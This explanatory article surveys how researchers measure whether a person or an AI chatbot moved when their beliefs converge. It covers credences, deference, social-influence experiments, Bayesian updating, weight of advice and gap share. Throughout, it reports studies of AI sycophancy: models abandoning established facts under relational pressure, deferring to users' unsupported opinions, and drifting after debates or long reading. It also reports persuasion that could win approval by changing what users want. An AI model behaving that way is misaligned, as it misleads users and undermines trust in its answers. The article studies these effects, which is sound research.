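# Measuring who moved when humans and AI systems come to share beliefs

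## What does it mean for a person and an AI to converge, and why ask who moved?

A person and an AI system converge when their positions on a question get closer, whoever caused the change. This can happen when someone discusses a policy, a diagnosis or a forecast with a chatbot. Researchers who study convergence want to know which side moved and why. They borrow their methods from social psychology, from research on how people use automated advice, and from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

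Suppose a person rates the claim that a city's new tram line will open on time at 30 out of 100, and a chatbot rates it at 80. They talk for ten minutes, and afterwards both say 50. The full record shows that the person moved up 20 points and the chatbot moved down 30. Someone who sees only the two final ratings can't tell who moved, because four different histories could have led to them.

| Route | Person, before and after | AI, before and after |
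| --- | --- | --- |
| The person moved | 30 → 50 | 50 → 50 |
| The AI moved | 50 → 50 | 80 → 50 |
| Both moved toward each other | 30 → 50 | 80 → 50 |
| Both followed a common source | 30 → 50 | 80 → 50 |

Mutual influence and a common source can produce the same before-and-after numbers. Suppose that halfway through the conversation the person opens a newspaper article reporting that about half of such lines open on time, and the chatbot's web search turns up the same article. Both move to 50 because of the article and would have done so without talking to each other. Detecting this requires a comparison, for instance with people and chatbots that get the article but never talk. Both causes can also contribute to the same change. The article might account for half of the person's 20 points and the chatbot's arguments for the rest.

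### What it is that moves

The numbers in the example are credences, which measure how probable someone takes a claim to be on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Belief in the everyday sense is coarser. It is the attitude of taking a claim to be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it with doubt, hope and fear as attitudes people can have toward the same proposition. Credences can converge without either party starting or ceasing to believe the claim. For example, someone whose credence that the tram line will open on time rises from 10 to 30 still does not believe that it will.

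A stance is a position for or against a claim, stated by a person or expressed in a model's output. Researchers can observe stances directly. A representation is something inside a mind or model that stands for a fact, such as what a reader's mind stores on learning that garden snails are hermaphrodites, or a pattern of activity in a model that carries the same information.

A language model plainly produces stances, but it is harder to tell whether it has credences. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated this as a question about prediction. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They asked 16 questions about each case, of which one asked for a probability,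 two for a rating on a scale, and thirteen for a decision.

Many of the decisions were mathematically equivalent. A bet that wins *r* points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the event's probability *p* satisfies *p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*r* + 1). A bet at two to one therefore calls for the same choice as an instruction to act above 33%. If a model behaves as though it held a credence, a single hidden number *z* for each case should predict all its answers, and the chance of acting should rise steadily with *z*. Smolin and Wilder wrote this as logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*), with *b* positive, where the logit is the logarithm of the odds.

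The formula worked well for the most capable models. With *z* inferred from some of the answers, it ranked the held-out answers with a score between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. The formula worked less well for weaker models, whose choices depended more on the wording. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet.

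So it is reasonable to ask a strong model for a number and treat the reply as an imperfect measurement. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the credences models report can violate basic axioms of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), set a stricter test for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate where the model has the relevant knowledge, coherent across related claims, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its answers. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their predictions and still deny that models believe anything. Asking who moved requires only the modest sense of belief, in which there is a number that predicts what the model will do and that can change.

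A chatbot can also give different probabilities for the same case. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which stretch of reasoning the model had produced. The chatbot's 80 in the tram example is therefore one of several answers it might have given, and part of a measured drop to 50 could be noise. Any part the conversation caused is an in-context change, which disappears when someone clears the conversation, whereas a person's beliefs can't be reset this way.

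### Why a side moves

The person could have moved 20 points through deference or through learning. Deference means adopting a position because the source holds it, without weighing the reasons for it oneself. She deferred if she moved because the chatbot said 80 and she assumes it knows about tram lines. Learning is a change of belief that rests on reasons or skills she keeps, such as the fact that half of such lines open late, which she can apply to the next project without the chatbot. Deference is often sensible, since nobody can check everything, but it leaves a person dependent on the source being right.

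Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. She would be showing automation bias if she had a letter from the contractor announcing a delay and still went up to 80.

Sycophancy is a failing in which an AI shifts toward the user's view by more than the user's evidence warrants. A chatbot is sycophantic if it drops from 80 to 50 because the user repeated the claim in an irritated tone, but not if it does so after reading the contractor's letter. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) connects sycophancy to training that rewards models for satisfying user preferences.

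Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pressed models to give up well-established facts by appealing to the relationship or to general scepticism, without offering evidence about the facts themselves. Some models available in October 2025 accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after being told that they and the user were friends and that friendship requires trust. Their successors from February 2026 held out longer in some cases but not all. The researchers were looking for conversations that make a model give way, so the study shows that such conversations exist but provides little evidence of how often ordinary users would stumble into one.

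Social psychologists studied a version of this problem long before chatbots, because people also say things they do not believe. Kelman (1953) studied seventh-grade pupils who heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their views and then wrote essays on the subject (*Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*). Pupils under strong pressure, who were promised a reward for agreeing, showed the most outward compliance in their essays, but pupils with more freedom showed the most private acceptance, measured by attitude change on a separate questionnaire.

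Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, further divided the kinds of inner change, using an experiment he described again in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006). Black college freshmen listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the 1954 US Supreme Court decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one that the speaker would see, one with the speaker only kept in mind, and one with neither condition. The powerful speaker's influence appeared only when the speaker would see the answers. The attractive speaker's influence lasted as long as the students were thinking about that speaker, and the credible speaker's influence needed neither condition. The practical lesson is to ask people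 again when the source of influence is absent.

A second distinction concerns causes. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) defined normative influence as influence to conform to another's expectations, and informational influence as influence to accept what another says as evidence about reality. Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students match the lengths of lines after other supposed participants had answered. The others unanimously gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials in each of two series, so each student had 24 chances to follow the group into error.

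Students made 7.08 errors on average when they answered face to face, and 5.92 when they sat behind partitions and coloured bulbs showed them the others' answers. The average behind partitions rose to 12.47 when the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, apparently because the reward gave students a group to be loyal to. People who judge such lines alone make less than one error on average, so much of the 5.92 looks informational, meaning that students took the others' answers as evidence. Some of it may not be, because many of the students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

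Deutsch and Gerard had some students write down their own answers before seeing the others'. Writing on a signed sheet that the experimenter would collect cut errors in the partitioned setting from 5.92 to 1.38. Even writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would ever see cut them to 3.90. A study of who moved has to record the person's first answer, but recording it may make the person less likely to change it.

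The two distinctions only partly overlap. According to the OpenTextBC textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance. But private acceptance is not the same as learning, because someone who trusts a gauge sincerely believes its reading and may have no other reason to believe it. A private questionnaire will therefore reveal who agreed with a chatbot only to be polite, but not who deferred to it in good faith.

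Deutsch and Gerard thought that a "measuring or computing machine" could influence a person's judgment much as other people do, except that the influence would probably run one way and would hardly count as normative. With chatbots, influence can run both ways. Jiang and colleagues measured both sides of a debate and found that the chatbot shifted more than the people. There is also more reason now to think that a machine's influence can be normative. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, point to older research showing that people respond socially to computers, and a chatbot that praises and apologises gives them more to respond to than a measuring machine does.

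Applying the idea of compliance to the chatbot is riskier. If a person returns to their old answer when asked again in private, that suggests they had agreed only outwardly. But a chatbot's answer will tend to return to 80 once its conversation is cleared, whether a good argument or an irritated user had lowered it.

### From one-way to two-way alignment

For a long time, alignment research had little reason to ask who moved. Long and Chilton describe the standard machine-learning definition of alignment as training models to act in accordance with human intentions. They describe the usual procedure as a pipeline in which developers collect human feedback, learn an objective from it, adjust the model, and release it. This approach treats the person as a fixed target, so if the person and the AI converge, the AI must have moved, and the convergence counts as progress.

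Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, find the same assumption in very different methods, including those that infer a person's goals from behaviour and those that learn from human ratings. They object that people form preferences partly through interaction, including interaction with the system under evaluation, so a test of whether people are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins their agreement by changing what they want. The timing of the test makes this worse. Kanwal and Tran draw on work by Carroll and colleagues, who argue that training on human ratings favours the judgments people make after the interaction. If the chatbot had persuaded the person to move from 30 to 80 and then asked her to rate its forecast, it could have received the highest rating without changing that forecast.

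Forbidding such influence does little to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues considered a rule that allows only policies at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran reply that doing nothing always satisfies this rule and would often be the recommendation in practice. They regard influence on people as unavoidable and want to govern it.

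Other researchers have made the person's adaptation part of the aim. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) reviews over 400 papers and treats alignment as both the familiar task of fitting AI to people and the task of helping people adjust their thinking and behaviour to AI. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, want people to engage critically with AI systems and evolve alongside them. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, built mutual adaptation into a training method called BiCA, though they tested it mainly with simulated people.

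If a person's move toward an AI's view can count as a success, agreement alone doesn't show that the move was one. The person's 20-point shift might be what supporters of two-way alignment hope for or what critics of one-way alignment fear. Long and Chilton count human adaptation as alignment only when it brings a person's trust and expectations into line with what the system can actually do. In one of their examples, a traveller tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100, and comes to expect the agent to remember this, which it cannot reliably do. The traveller has adapted to the agent but is wrong about what it can do, so the change doesn't meet their criterion. The criterion is sound for beliefs about the AI, but it doesn't settle which changes in beliefs about tram lines are good, because those have to be judged against the evidence.

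*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what can go wrong when agreement is used as the yardstick instead. The model concerns values, but its structure also applies to beliefs. Each simulated user has a position *V*, and the user's assistant has an estimate *M* of that position. The probability that the user relies on the assistant is exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the distance between *V* and *M* and γ sets how quickly reliance falls as that distance grows. The formula includes nothing about the outside world, so when *d* is zero the user relies on the assistant completely, even if both have drifted far from the values that suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It follows from how they chose to model trust and is not a finding about real users, whose reliance presumably also depends on whether the assistant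 turns out to be right. But users can't learn whether the assistant is right from its agreement with them. For example, if the contractor has already announced a delay, a person and a chatbot who both say 80 are both wrong, even though they agree perfectly.

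## How can one tell that a person, or a model, has changed its mind?

Two sides that agree at the end of a conversation may have agreed at the start, so a study of who moved has to measure each side's beliefs at least once before the conversation and once after. Each measurement contains some error. People round their answers, get tired and sometimes say what they think a researcher hopes to hear, while a model can answer the same question differently by chance. Researchers have to account for these errors before they attribute a change to the conversation.

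### Asking a person twice

The usual method is a before-and-after rating. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated a political issue on a three-item scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message it had written, and then immediately answered the same three items again.

The difference between the two ratings doesn't show what caused it. A person who rates the tram claim at 30 might change her rating to 35 ten minutes later because she has thought about it more. Researchers therefore also need a control group of people randomly assigned to do something else in the meantime. The estimated effect of the conversation is the average change among those who had it minus the average change among the controls.

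The control group matters most when a study recruits people because they hold a strong view. Suppose someone's rating of the tram claim varies between 40 and 60 from day to day, and a study admits only people who answer 50 or more. She will be admitted on one of her higher days, so her next answer will probably be lower even if nobody has talked to her, an effect called regression to the mean.

*Just the Facts* (2026) checked for regression to the mean in experiments where people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they endorsed at or above the midpoint of the scale. In the second experiment (903 participants), controls met the same entry rule but discussed an unrelated topic with the AI, and their belief fell by only 1.40 points. In the groups that discussed the theory with an AI that could use facts, belief fell across nearly the whole range of starting points, so regression to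 the mean explains little of the result.

Over longer periods the drift can be large enough to mislead. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), controls whose first ratings were above 5 gave lower ratings at the follow-up more than two weeks later, without any persuasion. The researchers split the control group at 5 to compare people whose ratings the chatbot had lowered with controls who had also started high. The persuaded people's ratings stayed at their new level while the controls' ratings fell, which suggests that the persuasion lasted. But this comparison involved only about 44 people, and the matching comparison for upward persuasion involved about 20 and found no significant difference.

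The first rating also has to come before anything that could affect it. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with the AI assistant Copilot, first asked about beliefs after participants had finished one of two tasks. Ratings were low then, and by the end of the second task they had risen more in the treated group. The difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the low starting point, and they concluded that most of the rise was probably recovery rather than a change of belief.

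People may also work out what a study is about and answer accordingly. Psychologists call the cues that invite this behavior "demand characteristics", a term *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces to Orne (1962). The paper also describes a test with a sample of more than 12,000, in which Mummolo and Peterson (2019) told participants the hypothesis outright and found that the measured effects did not change. A conversation may exert more pressure than a questionnaire, though, because someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for one side can easily guess which answer would count as a success.

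Researchers can reduce this pressure by hiding the purpose of the study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single overt conversation inside a survey moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of unannounced persuasion had little effect. A wish to please could explain some of this gap, but the researchers raise another possible explanation, that people in the eight-week study rarely encountered a persuasive conversation.

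### Reports that do not move

Rating scales can also hide changes in belief. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people complete ten trials on each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. On each trial, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to keep its accuracy on each task fixed. This experiment measured beliefs about the AI rather than about tram lines, but the same measurement problem arises for both.

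Since each answer was either right or wrong, the researchers could calculate how far a rating ought to move under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. They treated a person's starting belief *p* as though it rested on *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct answers and *f* errors, the belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With a starting belief of 60% and an *S* of 10, one error should lower the belief to 6/11 (about 55%), and one correct answer should raise it to 7/11 (about 64%). The researchers estimated *S* by asking people before each task what they would believe after one success or one failure. When the answers gave no usable estimate, the researchers mostly set *S* to 10.

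On average, ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), the same three researchers reexamined the 7,200 individual ratings and found that most had not changed, while those that had changed moved about as far as the rule requires on average. The change was exactly zero in 67.3% of cases, and 76.4% of changes were smaller than five points. The slope relating reported changes to those required by Bayes' rule, which would be 1 if they matched, was 0.494 overall (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.586) and 0.949 among ratings that changed at all (0.831 to 1.081). The researchers use "belief update gate" to mean that one should ask whether a rating moved before asking how far.

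Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the higher slope, 0.949, as the rate at which people learn once they pay attention, because the calculation selects cases by their outcome, using only the reports that moved. Suppose an AI makes five errors in a row, each of which should lower a person's belief by two points, and does. If she only sets the slider to multiples of ten, four of her reports don't change and the fifth drops by ten. Her average change over the five trials is two points, which is correct, but the one report that moved makes her look five times too reactive.

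Some of the zeros probably come from rounding. Only 87 of the 2,352 nonzero changes were smaller than two points, so people rarely used the finest steps on the scale. Fatigue may have contributed too. About 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task, compared with roughly 29% to 33% in later ones. People might also have changed their reports less often because they had settled on a view by then.

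Rounding and fatigue probably don't fully explain why some participants never moved the slider in 30 trials. The feedback they saw differed from their stated beliefs as much as other participants' feedback differed from theirs. Their ratings were about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's error fell from about 31 points to 21. Rounding would not easily hide a correction of that size, so some of these people probably failed to learn, or stopped bothering to report what they had learned.

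The reports that changed followed the evidence. People were more likely to change a report when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and among the reports that changed, an outcome ten points further away went with about two more points of movement. Because only some reports change, an average can mislead in any study of this kind. If a chatbot shifts a group by ten points on average, everyone may have moved ten points, or a fifth of the group may have moved fifty while the rest didn't move.

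### Five ways to respond to an AI

An average also combines people who moved toward the AI with people who moved away from it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) separated the two groups in an experiment with 304 people. Participants rated factual claims and contested opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI's response, and then gave a new rating. They could not choose 50%, so they had to take a side. The AI was always right about the factual claims, though participants did not know this. On the opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half.

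Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each rating, so that a belief *x* runs from −50 to 50 and its sign shows which side the person is on. The AI's stance *a* is either 1 or −1. A belief switch occurs when the sign of *x* changes. The belief shift is *a* × (*x* after − *x* before), which is positive when the person moves toward the AI. If a chatbot argues that the tram line will open on time and a person's belief in that claim goes from 30 to 45, her belief shift is 15 and there is no belief switch. The belief shift does not account for how far she could have moved, whereas the weight of advice divides a person's movement by the distance to the advice.

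From these quantities the researchers defined five categories.

| Category | What the person does | Share, by the AI's actual stance | Share, by the stance the person perceived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip | Crosses over to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Already agrees with the AI and becomes more certain | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Still disagrees with the AI but becomes less certain | 9.0% | 9.6% |
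| Unchanged | Leaves the slider where it was | 22.1% | the same |
| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's stance | 19.3% | 12.2% |

A study that recorded only which side people ended up on would have missed reinforcement and weakening, which together make up more than a third of the responses. Reinforcement is especially easy to overlook because the person never seems to change her mind.

More than a third of the deviation, which looks like resistance to the AI, came from participants misunderstanding the AI's stance. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side they thought the AI had taken, and some had misread it. When the researchers classified the responses by perceived stance, deviation fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. Some of the remainder could be noise. Every trial included an AI response, so the experiment doesn't show how much people's ratings would have moved if they had answered twice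 without one. The second slider also displayed the first rating, which may have kept some people close to it.

### What people say and what they do with money

Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, so researchers sometimes check whether people's choices change when something is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

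People rated the AI far higher than the human advisers, by 0.98 standard deviations for how rational the adviser seemed, 0.92 for trustworthiness and 0.91 for how convincing the advice was. Those who talked to the AI were also slightly more likely to say that the advice had changed their minds. Yet none of the differences in average donations was statistically significant. People gave an average of £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

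This is good evidence that people can think highly of an adviser without changing their behaviour, but weaker evidence that the advice had no effect. The researchers' analysis found only weak to moderate support for no difference, and the averages could be equal even if people moved in opposite directions. A few participants in the advice groups changed their planned donation by more than £50. People in these groups had also stated an amount before the chat, whereas the group without advice had not. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with erasable pads suggests that giving a first answer can make people reluctant to change it, even if nobody else will see it.

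The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to give advice but no position to argue for. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI that tried to persuade people, measured their actions as well as their attitudes, and found sizeable effects on political behaviour. So AI can change what people do, but researchers have to measure this directly because ratings of the adviser and people's own accounts of being persuaded are not reliable substitutes.

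### Three kinds of change in a model

The donation experiment also leaves open whether the model changed its mind. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to participants in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average.

A change of output is any difference between two answers, including one due to chance. An in-context change is a difference caused by the current conversation. A change of weights is a change that training makes to the model's numerical parameters, and it can affect every later conversation. The move from £97 to £37 was a change of output. The researchers attribute it to the model accommodating each user's perspective, which would also make it an in-context change. Their experiment did not alter any weights.

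To identify an in-context change, researchers first need to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant happens. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured this for nine models on judgments such as whether a text was toxic. The researchers repeated the question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. Verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% to 71% under scripted pushback. The study used items on which the models were likely to be unsure, so the rates are probably lower for ordinary questions.

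Models change some verdicts even when no one challenges them, so their rate of change after a challenge has to be compared with that random rate. After one challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts, many times its random rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%, only slightly more than it did without a challenge, so most of those changes might have happened anyway.

The next step, the cleared-conversation comparison, is to ask the model the same question with and without the conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) for the probability of answer *y* to question *x* with no other context, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) for the probability after the model has seen context *c*. The difference between the two is the effect of the context.

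In the tram example, a researcher would ask for the chatbot's rating several times in new conversations and several times at the end of the original one. If the answers cluster around 80 in the new conversations and around 50 in the original, the original conversation caused the drop. If new conversations also start giving 50, something else must have caused it, such as retraining, a memory feature, or a news story that the chatbot's web search now finds. Researchers can't reset a person this way, so studies of people need a control group.

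### Drift as context accumulates

Geng and colleagues used the comparison to measure how far models drift over long sessions. In one part of the study, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. When the other model argued by presenting facts, GPT-5's stated position changed in 72.7% of cases.

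The researchers also tested actions by giving the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a view. Someone who supports veganism, for example, might be expected to choose a vegan restaurant. After the debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 40.0%. Claude's actions shifted more often than its stated views, while GPT-5's shifted less often. A model's stated view can therefore be an unreliable guide to its behaviour, as people's ratings were in the donation experiment.

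Models changed their answers even when nobody was trying to persuade them. Geng and colleagues gave them up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then asked 51 political survey questions. Grok 4 changed its answer in 27.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. The answers moved toward the politics of what the model had read. When the models searched the web and took notes, the shifts were mostly smaller, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions.

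Judging by the rates of random change in *Jagged Judges*, although its models and tasks were different, a shift of 1.7% could easily be noise, but one of 54.7% could not. The debate figures are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose questions on which the models often disagreed, and the other party was always another model rather than a person.

They also measured movement on a scale from 0 to 100, counting any move away from the model's starting side as positive. GPT-5 moved 29.2 points on average after a debate. Regression to the mean also affects this measure, because a first answer that is extreme by chance is usually followed by a milder one, and that change would be counted as persuasion. This effect probably explains little of a 29-point shift, but it would matter for a shift of two or three points.

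It is less clear why reading changes a model's answers. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question and found that this did not consistently reduce the shift. They concluded that a text's overall framing has more influence than its specific arguments. If that is right, much of the shift would be hard to defend as a reasonable response to evidence. But they chose the sentences by similarity of meaning, which they concede can miss deeper kinds of relevance.

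Descriptions of such results often do not clearly distinguish context from training. *The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), Geng's own summary for a general audience, opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. In the experiment, the model only read the text in its context. Its weights stayed the same, and a new conversation would have started without the text.

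### How much of the change is due to the user

Once researchers know that a conversation changed a model's answer, they can ask whether the change was reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) point out in *BASIL* that a user's opinion can itself be evidence. If a user says the tram will be late, a sensible listener might think a delay slightly more likely, since the user may know something. To find out how much a model changes its answer because the opinion is the user's, they compared three versions of the same question. The first gave only the evidence, the second added that a named third party believed a certain outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person's name with "I".

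They measured the differences in log-odds. A change of 0.62 takes a probability of 50% to about 65%, and a change of 0.07 takes it to about 52%. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

| Model | Effect of adding a third party's opinion | Further effect of making it the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
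| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model moved further when the opinion was the user's, but the amounts differed greatly. Most of GPT-4o mini's movement occurred no matter who expressed the opinion, so comparing only the neutral version with the user's version would make it look more sycophantic than it was. The two small Llama models hardly responded to a third party's opinion but moved a long way when the opinion was the user's.

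Atwell and colleagues treat the further effect as sycophancy. This is reasonable when the user has no better information than the third party, as in their prompts. In real conversations, users often know more, particularly about their own lives, so a model would not necessarily be wrong to give their word extra weight.

BASIL's other measure asks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were going to happen and if it were not. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should say after seeing the evidence. Suppose the chatbot puts the chance of the tram line opening on time at 80%. It also says that a contractor's letter announcing a delay has a 20% chance of appearing if the line will open on time and an 80% chance if it won't. After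 reading the letter it should say

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

A drop from 80 to 50 then follows from the model's own estimates. If its answer falls to 35 because the user added "I think it will be late" without giving any further reason, the extra 15 points are an error by those same estimates.

This method needs no correct answer to compare with, so researchers can use it on moral questions too. It doesn't show whether the model's estimates are accurate, since a model could be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Sycophancy can even reduce the measured error, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. Some models responded too weakly to the evidence, and deferring to the user happened to move them closer to the figure Bayes' rule gives.

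They avoid claims about what goes on inside the models and call the stated probabilities "behavioral commitments". They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 600 cases in which its answers had been most consistent with Bayes' rule. The retrained model favoured the user much less (the further effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12) but responded more to other people's opinions (the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66). Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, this change would carry over into new conversations, unlike anything a user says in a chat.

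### Sycophancy and useful updating

Given the retraining result, deferring to users and responding to other sources may be connected. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this directly in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave four recent models multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. As in BASIL, the models followed the user's claim more often than a neutral third party's. They followed a claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than either. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

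If training for approval had taught models to agree only to please the user, they should agree less when told that the user will never see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see their reply or that only a private grader would, and found little difference in how much they agreed. This is evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to their audience, but training for approval may still have created a habit of agreeing regardless of who will read the answer.

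The researchers instead propose that models respond to information in the conversation generally, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight. If so, a model that resists users may also resist good evidence, and a comparison of two Anthropic models fits this view. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these cases the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct. Part of the difference in how the models respond to users is therefore that Opus 5 changes its answers less for anybody, so the user figures alone don't show that it is the better model.

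Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, chosen to reduce sycophantic answers while disturbing ordinary ones as little as possible. Sycophancy fell, including on new kinds of question and under new forms of pressure, and general performance hardly changed. But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, even when their first answers had been wrong.

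When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of models following credible sources, with no user opinions in the prompts, about a third of the 1,000 weights matched those from the original search. Repeating the original search with fresh examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. So sycophancy and following credible sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all, at least in these small models. Larger models may differ. The finding is also limited to factual questions, and the researchers saw no consistent sign that the same weights support flattery or excessive praise.

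The size of a model's movement therefore doesn't show whether the movement was good or bad. A test needs some cases where the model should change its answer and some where it shouldn't, because a model that never moves will get a perfect score on a test containing only unsupported claims.

### After the conversation ends

A person keeps a changed view after the conversation ends. In the study of moral ratings described above, people whose ratings a chatbot had lowered kept their new views for more than two weeks. A model's in-context change lasts only while the text that caused it stays in the context. Geng and colleagues measured the models immediately after the debates and the reading, and did not test whether the shifts would weaken as a session went on. However, memory features can carry material from one session into the next, and developers can make a change permanent by retraining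 the model.

If the chatbot has no memory of the tram conversation and isn't retrained on it, the result looks different a day later. During the session, the person moved up 20 points and the chatbot moved further, down 30, so that both finished at 50. The next morning she still gives 50, but the chatbot, opened in a new window, gives 80 again. The gap between them has shrunk from 50 points to 30, entirely because she moved.

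## How is the closing of a gap divided between the two sides?

A side's gap share is the fraction of the closed distance due to that side's movement. In the tram example, the person's share was 40% when the conversation ended and 100% the next morning, once the chatbot had returned to 80. The gap share extends a measure that researchers use when only one side can move.

### When only one side can move

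Studies of AI advice often use the judge-advisor design. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages: a person makes a first prediction, sees the AI's advice, and makes a final decision. The advice stays the same, so any movement is the person's. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

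Someone who starts at 30, hears 80 and ends at 40 has a weight of advice of 10/50, or 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

The ratio can be misleading when the first answer is already close to the advice. Someone who starts at 78, hears 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 2, though she has moved only four points. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped rounds in which the first forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, then set any remaining ratio below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. But this second step gives a person who moved away from the advice the same score as one who ignored it.

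The measured weight on advice also depends on how answers are averaged. If a person ignores advice that is 10 points away and moves 40 points toward advice that is 50 points away, her average weight is 0.4. A single weight fitted to both answers by least squares is about 0.77, because larger gaps count for more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a human expert had the highest simple average (0.44), followed by a personal AI (0.41) and a company's AI (0.38). With fitted weights, the company's AI was highest (0.65) and the other two were level at 0.55. The confidence intervals around the fitted weights overlap heavily, so the study gives little reason to rank the three.

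Researchers have also reversed the design so that a language model receives the advice. *Human aversion?* (2025) gave a model predictions from two advisers and credited more influence to the one whose prediction was closer to the model's final answer. Closeness is an unreliable measure of influence, because an adviser who already agreed with the model will also end up close to its final answer.

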